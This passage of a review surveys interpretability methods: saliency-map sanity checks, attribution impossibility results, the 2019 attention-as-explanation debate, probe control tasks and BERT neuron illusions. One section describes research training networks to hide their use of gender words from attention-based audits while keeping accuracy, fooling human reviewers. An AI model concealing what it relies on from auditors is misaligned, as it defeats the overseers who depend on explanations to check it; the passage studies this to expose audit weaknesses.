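where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. In this test low similarity counts as good, so random specks not only pass but get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

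Their other objection is that the cascading test randomizes layers starting from the output, so the lower layers that haven't yet been randomized still pass on the same activations. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass in the image, randomizing the layers above them can't make the network respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that when two equally large groups of neurons connect to a new neuron with random weights, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other, the chance that the stronger group makes a positive contribution but the weaker group makes a larger one is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomizing a layer may barely change the output.

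Binder and colleagues tried to explain why two kinds of test disagreed. When they blurred parts of 1,000 images and recorded how the predictions changed, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants predicted the changes better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This is nearly the reverse of the 2018 ranking. But images with parts missing can disrupt a network's predictions, so some researchers instead remove the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and train a new network. Sixt and colleagues point out that in an earlier study using this method, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did worse than choosing pixels at random.

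### The revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their "smooth" version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, so that noise earns less credit, and it randomizes from the bottom layer up. Their "efficient" version compares no maps at all. It sorts a map's scores into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram (a measure of how evenly the scores spread over the bins), and does the same after randomizing the entire network:

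q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, for instance, q is 0.5. The idea is that a random network should have a more disorderly explanation. A map of pure noise should get about 0 because it is equally disorderly before and after randomization. An edge detector should also get about 0 because its map stays the same, but the original test could catch only the edge detector.

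The new scores changed the rankings. Gradient-based methods lost the most from smoothing, and the efficient test ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. But in some settings it ranked LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad slightly below random attributions, which is hard to accept as a measure of their quality. Hedström and colleagues then measured the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the revised tests scored highest in all 16 settings, but often by very little. The efficient test scored between 0.55 and 0.74, and the original between 0.52 and 0.69.

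### What a pass or a failure establishes

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Every method Hedström and colleagues tried showed some sensitivity. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check and object only to ranking the methods that pass, which seems right because noise easily improves a score.

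How much a failed randomization test shows depends on which weights the researcher randomized. If a map stays the same when all the weights are random, it contains nothing that the network learned, although a correct map might look the same on an easy task. When only the top layers are random, an unchanged map may reflect what the unchanged lower layers compute.

The case against guided backpropagation and the positive form of LRP is stronger than either of these because it does not depend on randomizing the weights. Given one trained network and one photograph, these methods produce nearly the same map for two different classes, so the map cannot explain why the network preferred one class to the other. The objection about SSIM does not help the methods here, because noise can only make two maps look less alike. The maps may still help show which parts of an image activate the early layers.

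Researchers have kept using the tests. For example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both to networks that locate objects as well as name them.

### Searching for unknown shortcuts

Developers often want saliency maps to show whether a network relies on a shortcut. One network for detecting hip fractures, for example, relied on the type of scanner. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal such shortcuts to somebody who doesn't already suspect them. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as defective if adding the same feature to other images moved more than 85% of them into that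 class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

Four saliency methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) could reveal a tag or stripes if the user knew what to look for and chose images that contained it. They did worse on the blur. They also highlighted the signal for normal networks that did not rely on it. An unsuspecting user may have only images without the signal, and on those the maps gave no conclusive sign that a network was defective.

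Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, no explanation helped participants detect the defective networks. With a warning, SmoothGrad still did not help. Only a method that measures a network's dependence on a concept the user names in advance helped, and only when the shortcut was visible.

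*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, using a different measure to argue that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. The user study's findings are harder to rebut, because information in a map is of little use if people overlook it.

### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients held up fairly well in the randomization dispute because its gradients depend on the weights. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raised a different problem, which affects every method that is both complete (its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

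Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, that the baseline reaches outside the range of interest (a black image normally does), and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature raises the output, and decides from the feature's score alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user correctly recognizes each of the two possible behaviours, in both cases for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

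specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit.

Two models with one feature show why. In both, the baseline is 0 and the current value is 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B is f(x) = 4x up to x = 0.4 and f(x) = 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But raising the feature slightly from 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The score reflects the total change in output from the baseline to the current value, while the user's question is only about how the output changes near the current value. The plain gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, so it distinguishes the two models, although it is reliable only for very small changes.

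The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on ten networks trained on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people usually read a map by region.

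The mistake occurs in medical research too. Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who, in a study of cancer trials, took scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Scores from a complete and linear method do not justify that conclusion. Correlated features cause a further problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can meet three natural conditions at once, including faithfulness and stability.

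Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the question and testing it directly on the model. To learn whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a prediction, a user can change those pixels many times and watch the output. They calculate that, for models whose output cannot change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 trials would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never report a false one. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach suits a user who already has a particular watermark in mind.

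## Attention weights as explanations, 2019 to 2022

A saliency map requires an extra calculation beyond the network's own. Networks with attention seemed to make this unnecessary because they already compute a weight for every word when making a prediction. Researchers in language processing had treated these weights as explanations for several years before a series of papers tested the practice in 2019. The papers disagreed partly about the evidence and partly about whether an explanation has to be the only one possible.

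### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer combines vectors from many positions, usually the words of a text, into a single vector. It multiplies the vector at each position j by trained weights to get a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The position that receives the information has a query q, which the layer compares with every key:

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

y = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ

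Here d is the number of entries in a key. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights, and the output y is the weighted sum of the values.

This example uses the three-word review "a dull film". To keep the arithmetic short, the query and the keys are single numbers, so √d is 1. The query is 2.

| Word | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
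|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | (1, 1) |
| dull | 3.1 | 6.2 | 492.7 | 0.90 | (3, 4) |
| film | 2 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.10 | (4, 3) |

The output is about 0.90 × (3, 4) + 0.10 × (4, 3) = (3.1, 3.9), which is close to the value of "dull". If the network then classifies the review as negative, a reader would naturally conclude that "dull" was the reason.

An older version of attention computes the scores with a small network instead of a product. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues note in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022) that the two versions generally give the same results. Transformers run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side in every layer. BERT's base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

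Attention weights require no extra computation, and anyone can display them as shading over a text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) adds that these maps resemble human reading patterns, unlike the opaque internal states of earlier networks. Some people used the weights for serious purposes. One group, for example, used the attention on words such as "she" and "he" to check for gender bias in programs that guess people's occupations.

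### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights as explanations mainly on recurrent networks called LSTMs. An LSTM processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. Their version processed the text in both directions, so the vector for each word could contain information from the whole text. An attention layer then combined these vectors, and a final layer made the prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and medical records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

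They argued that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. They used two such measures, the gradient and "leave-one-out", which deletes a word and records how much the output changes. To compare two rankings of the words, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, and the average between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed considerably more with each other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the LSTM had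 caused the low agreement, because the attention weight on a word applies to a vector that mixes information from many words.

They also expected that different weights should lead to different predictions. To test this they kept the rest of the network fixed and shuffled the weights at random, which often barely changed the output. They then searched for the most different weights α̃ that would leave the prediction almost the same:

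maximise JSD(α̃, α), with a change in output of at most ε

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. For classification, the prediction could change by at most ε = 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but the search found weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. Many other texts also had alternatives close to the maximum divergence. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because those predictions depend on a few telling words.

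Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. They acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out are not a ground truth, and that a prediction may have more than one plausible explanation.

### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the prediction, regardless of how earlier layers had processed the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In "a dull film", for example, setting the weight on "dull" to zero would raise the weight on "film" from 0.10 to almost 1.

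"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) compared removing the sentence with the highest attention weight with removing a random one, using four collections of reviews and questions. In 84 to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the model's prediction. When only one of them did, it was usually removing the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights carried some information about which sentences affected the prediction.

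Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the prediction changed, and repeated this in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. For every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. This comparison somewhat favours the gradient because it measures what pushes the decision up or down, while an attention weight has no sign, so a word with a large weight can still count against the prediction.

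The amount of mixing made a large difference. Predictions changed after fewer removals when each vector included only a word's near neighbours, and after fewer still with no mixing. Without mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the LSTM.

### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the alternative weights. In one of the datasets, an average review has 179 words and the network reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result.

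Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the binary classification tasks and LSTM design from Jain and Wallace's paper. The simplest was to train the network with equal weights on every word. This barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) on the two news datasets, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets because a task that doesn't require learned attention weights is a poor test of whether such weights explain anything. One of those datasets had also given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations.

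To measure how much attention weights vary by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more networks that differed only in their random starting values. On short film reviews (the SST dataset), the weights stayed surprisingly similar. For patients without diabetes, they varied widely between networks, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients less surprising. The variation is also a problem for those who defend attention as explanation, because equally accurate networks would give users different explanations of the same record.

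Their next test took the LSTM's weights and froze them into a simpler network that processes each word on its own. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. The table gives the F1 scores of the simpler network with weights from various sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
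| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights helped more than the weights the simpler network learned for itself, although on the short reviews the differences were small.

The adversarial LSTM in the last row came from their fourth test. Instead of changing weights text by text, they trained a whole new network to imitate the original's predictions with different attention:

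loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ rewards attention that differs more from the original network's. On all four remaining datasets, they found networks with substantially different attention (an average JSD above 0.4) and about the same F1 scores. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that very different attention can accompany the same predictions. But their search exaggerated how easy this is, because it found much larger differences than a single trained network could reach with a similar effect on its predictions.

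### What the reply established

Wiegreffe and Pinter took the poor performance of adversarial weights in the simpler network as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about words and predictions. This is a good argument against the claim that the weights are arbitrary, but it does not show that they are faithful. The test measures whether the weights pick out words useful for the task, not whether the LSTM relied on those words.

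On the long film reviews, with the setting used for the table, the adversarial LSTM had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original. But the simpler network scored only 0.700 with the adversarial LSTM's weights, less than with equal weights. The adversarial LSTM must have obtained its information about the reviews in a way that its weights, read as weights on words, do not show. The test cannot rule out that an ordinary LSTM does the same to a lesser degree.

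The remaining dispute was about uniqueness. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if a prediction stays the same whether the weights highlight "waste" or "was", nobody can conclude that the network made that prediction because it attended to "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers one explanation, not necessarily the only one. Jain and Wallace had allowed for several explanations but thought that in that case a model should highlight all of them.

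Wiegreffe and Pinter have a point when a text contains redundant evidence. If a review includes both "dull" and "tedious", and either word alone would lead to a negative prediction, a map that highlights only one of them is incomplete but not false. Still, a user who thinks the highlighted word is the only reason would wrongly expect the prediction to change without it.

Redundancy does not explain the example with "was", though, because that word is not evidence of a bad film. The LSTM's vector at "was" probably contained information from the rest of the review. If so, the alternative map is misleading because it labels a mixed vector with a single word. The original map has the same defect, even if "waste" looks like a sensible reason.

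Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that it is reasonable to demand a unique explanation when a user wants to know how a model connects inputs to outputs, but not when the explanation only needs to be plausible. Accepting the demand in the first case was a large concession, because people had valued attention weights for coming from inside the network, which is no advantage when plausibility is enough.

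### Low attention on words the network uses

An explanation that only has to look right can be dangerous in an audit, as Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on impermissible words)

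The penalty is zero when those words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%. It does not discourage the network from using the words in other ways.

In one task, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. They had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so gender was a strong clue. An ordinary LSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gender words and was 96.4% accurate. When training penalised attention to those words, their share fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. An LSTM given no gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised one was still using them.

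Three graduate students then looked at 50 predictions with the attention highlighted. With ordinary attention, they judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the penalised network, they judged that gender had influenced none, and they rated the highlighting almost as trustworthy as the original (2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale). Weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training got the lowest possible rating, 1.00, because they mostly fell on a single uninformative word. Three people is a small sample, but the accuracy figures alone show that low attention on a word doesn't prove that a network ignores it.

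The networks kept the information in at least two ways. In an LSTM, it moved to neighbouring words before it reached the attention layer. On a task of identifying gender from pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training, and the LSTM still got over 99% of cases right. A simpler network that could not mix information between words fell to about 50%. During training, that network had instead made the vectors of the impermissible words much longer, so that even a tiny attention weight passed on much of their information.

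The method did not always work. When the task was to judge a film review followed by an unrelated sentence, and the review's words were impermissible, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. BERT stayed above 90% with almost no attention on the review. These experiments show that an auditor who relies on attention has to trust whoever trained the network, but because the networks were trained to mislead, the results do not measure how misleading ordinary attention is.

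### What the weights leave out

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides in 2019 argued mainly from experiments. The formula for attention gives two further reasons for caution, which also apply to transformers.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that the output of an attention head often does not determine its weights. Suppose three words have values that are single numbers, 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Adding a multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights changes neither their total nor the output.

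Let T be the matrix with one row for each word, containing its value after the head's final multiplication. The head's output is AT, where A contains the attention weights. Adding any matrix Ã with ÃT = 0 to A leaves the output unchanged. If the text has n words and the values have d_v dimensions, each row of A has at least n − d_v independent changes of this kind. Requiring the weights in a row to add up to 1 removes at most one of them. The softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough change keeps them all positive, though the change may have to be smaller when nearly all the weight falls on one word. In BERT d_v is 64, so the problem affects texts longer than about 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which are common.

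Brunner and colleagues therefore proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. In the three-word example, both sets of weights reduce to (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). These numbers no longer add up to 1, and in other cases some may be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a version that keeps the sum at 1.

The proof revived the uniqueness dispute in another form. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts alternative weights only if the head's own queries and keys could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter had similarly required that alternative weights come from a trained network. The objection is fair if the question is what else the model might have done. It matters less if the question is which weights affected the output, because part of the actual weights had no effect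 on it, whether or not the head could have produced others.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed to a simpler omission. The output is a sum of weights times vectors, and a map of the weights ignores the size of the vectors. They proposed to measure each word's contribution by the length of the weighted vector:

contribution of word j = ‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

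Here f(xⱼ) is the word's value vector after the head's final multiplication. If the weights in "a dull film" stay the same but the vector for "dull" shrinks from (3, 4) to (0.15, 0.2), its length falls from 5 to 0.25. The vector for "film" is still (4, 3), with length 5.

| Word | Weight | Length of vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| film | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 |

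The word with a weight of 0.9 now contributes less than half as much as the word with a weight of 0.1, but a map of the weights would look the same.

Earlier work had found that many heads in BERT put large weights on the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage, even though changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the separator contributed little. Effective attention, a separate calculation, gives good support for this because it also removed the separator's peak in the middle layers. A likely reason for the large weights is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no input is useful to it.

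Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on a translation system by checking whether it matched English words to the German words that human annotators had paired with them. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using the weights alone and 25.0% using their measure, compared with 28.4% for a conventional alignment program. The human pairs show which words correspond but not which ones the system used, so this evidence is partly about plausibility.

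Length is also an incomplete measure, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may not use a large contribution. The correction describes what goes into one head's output, which is not enough to explain a prediction.

### Agreement as a yardstick

Few researchers had challenged Jain and Wallace's other argument, that attention disagrees with established measures of importance. The argument depends on those measures agreeing with one another. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do, using an LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They compared five attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, two versions of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of a text. For DistilBERT, they combined the attention weights of all layers into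 one score per word.

On film reviews, the LSTM results support Jain and Wallace. The five methods agreed with one another fairly well, with an average τ between 0.44 and 0.97, but attention agreed with them much less, at 0.11 to 0.25. For DistilBERT, hardly any of the methods agreed with one another, so attention's disagreement with them is not evidence against attention in particular. Even the two versions of SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had an average τ of no more than 0.18 on any dataset.

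Part of the disagreement may come from τ itself, which counts every pair of words, including the many unimportant ones. In one review, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", and their maps looked roughly alike, but the average τ was 0.01. Neely and colleagues recommended that researchers stop judging explanations by agreement between methods and instead have people check whether the explanations match their intuition. Dropping agreement, a doubtful test of faithfulness, is sound advice, but checking against intuition tests plausibility, and Pruthi and colleagues' penalised network had passed that kind of test.

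Bibal and colleagues reviewed the literature that followed "Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation". They found that researchers often worked on different tasks and networks without citing each other, and lacked common definitions of explanation and faithfulness. According to work they reviewed, the role of attention depends on the task. When a network classifies a single text, attention acts more like a simple gate than an explanation, but in translation, or when a network compares two texts, changing the weights seriously hurts performance. The original debate was mostly about single texts, so neither side's results should be assumed to apply to other tasks.

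Bibal and colleagues also describe two kinds of repair. Some researchers changed the training of recurrent networks so that each word's vector stays closer to the word itself, which directly addresses the mixing problem. Others trained attention to match the words that people mark as important. Bibal and colleagues consider the second approach promising because it can also improve accuracy. But it trains the weights to look right, and the experiments with impermissible words show that training can change the weights without changing what a network uses. Bibal and colleagues leave open how to measure faithfulness.

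User studies gave little further support for using attention as an explanation. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) compared attention with other kinds of explanation by how well each helped people understand a model, and concluded that attention cannot serve as one.

Researchers still look at attention weights, but for a more modest purpose. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* treats them as a source of hypotheses to check by removing components. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of a hypothesis that failed. It studies why language models sometimes use a word they were told not to use, and whether they attend to the instruction differently when they fail. In the hardest cases, average attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The paper describes attention weights as a signal of routing,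 which does not directly show what information the model uses.

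## Misleading readings of neurons, probes and feature pictures, 2018 to 2023

Attention weights show which positions a layer draws on, but not what the vectors at those positions represent. To study what they represent, researchers have trained probes on activations, read the sentences that most activate a neuron, and generated images that activate it. Each method easily produces a clear answer, even if it is wrong.

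### Probes that learn the task themselves

A linear probe for parts of speech takes a word's activation vector h and computes a score for each tag, such as noun or verb:

scores = Ah + b

Training adjusts the linear probe's parameters, A and b, on labelled sentences while the network under study stays fixed. Some researchers preferred a probe with a hidden layer, W₂ReLU(W₁h), because a network might store a property nonlinearly. Such a probe is itself a small neural network, and it can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun even if h only identifies the word.

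Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise. They studied ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and a real task with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with random tags, and the probe has to learn them word by word. They then defined

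selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random control task. In finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored 92.3%, slightly below its 93.0% on the control task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

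Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), and earlier studies had found the same order. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word, which is easier there.

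Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random tags. Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Each word always gets the same random tag, so activations that identify the word help with the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a new kind of probe that scored 74.5% on random tags. Selectivity would have ranked this probe worst in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked it best. Selectivity is therefore most informative for comparing probes on the same activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so a probe that memorises a lot raises the count.

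### Information that is present but unused

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks keep information that their task does not require. The networks were trained to determine whether one sentence follows from another. One experiment used only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task.

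A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the same network was trained on equally many ordinary pairs, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two training sets.

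An artificial task gave a similar result. The network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and a probe could predict well above chance whether the letter "c" appeared later in a string, even though its presence was random. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps some of it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a repair, which is to remove the information and see whether the network gets worse at its own task. If a linear probe finds a property along a direction u of length 1, the edited activation is

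h′ = h − (h·u)u

In the earlier two-number example of praise and complaint, u is (1, −1)/√2. Removing that direction turns both the praise (2, 1) and the complaint (1, 2) into (1.5, 1.5), and the other pair into (4.5, 4.5), so no probe can tell praise from complaint. In a real network, other directions usually carry the property too. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the edited activations, removed what it found, and repeated this until no linear probe beat always choosing the most common label by more than one percentage point. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

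They applied this to BERT's last layer as BERT predicted hidden words from their context. BERT got about 57% of the words right before any removal.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Always choosing the most common label | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 84.4% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 90.7% | 86.1% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
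| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 56.9% | 57.5% |

A probe finds the start of a phrase far more often than guessing would, but BERT depends little on that information at this layer. It depends much more on the type of name, which the probe identifies only slightly better than guessing would. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy most on function words. Accuracy on determiners, such as "the", fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

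Amnesic probing removed 820 directions for grammatical relations, although the vectors had only 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 4.7%, the same as when random directions were removed, so the drop is not evidence that the model uses grammatical relations. The method also removes anything that correlates with the target property, and it leaves nonlinear traces from which later layers could sometimes recover the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore advise caution about causal conclusions.

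*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) alters the encoded property instead of only deleting it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction cannot test whether a network needs the information. This is a good reason to train a new probe after each removal.

Probes have held up well against these doubts, provided that researchers add controls and claim only that the information is present in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. Researchers also design controls for specific shortcuts they suspect a probe may use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed.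 Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control. Linear probes later served as a simple baseline for sparse autoencoders and outperformed them in several tests.

### One neuron with several apparent meanings

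Reading a neuron requires no labels. A researcher runs many sentences through the network, sorts them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and looks for something the top ten have in common.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's last layer. They used the vector at the marker that opens each input, which researchers often take to represent the whole sentence. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have reached a clear and confident interpretation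 of the neuron.

To see how common this was, the study used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a larger random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
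| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

Neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. The random directions are a useful null control because nobody had reason to expect them to mean anything. They showed patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern in a neuron is no evidence that BERT uses that neuron as a unit of meaning.

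Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each dataset covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so a linear classifier can easily tell the datasets apart. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. People also see patterns that may not be there, and some annotators find them much more often than others.

The geometry alone can create the illusion. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the neuron's value is the first. Questions about songs cluster around (5, 9) in one dataset, sentences with dates cluster around (5, −9) in another, and everything else in both datasets has a first number below 3. The ten examples that activate the neuron most are therefore all about songs in the first dataset and all about dates in the second. The neuron's value is about 5 for both, so it cannot distinguish songs from dates,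 and each list is coherent because of the clusters.

Despite the illusion, Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence that some directions in BERT have a meaning that holds across datasets. They divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation, from lowest to highest, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets, but almost none would have by chance. The words that passed most often were common ones such as "can" and "is", which are less interesting descriptions of a neuron than "songs".

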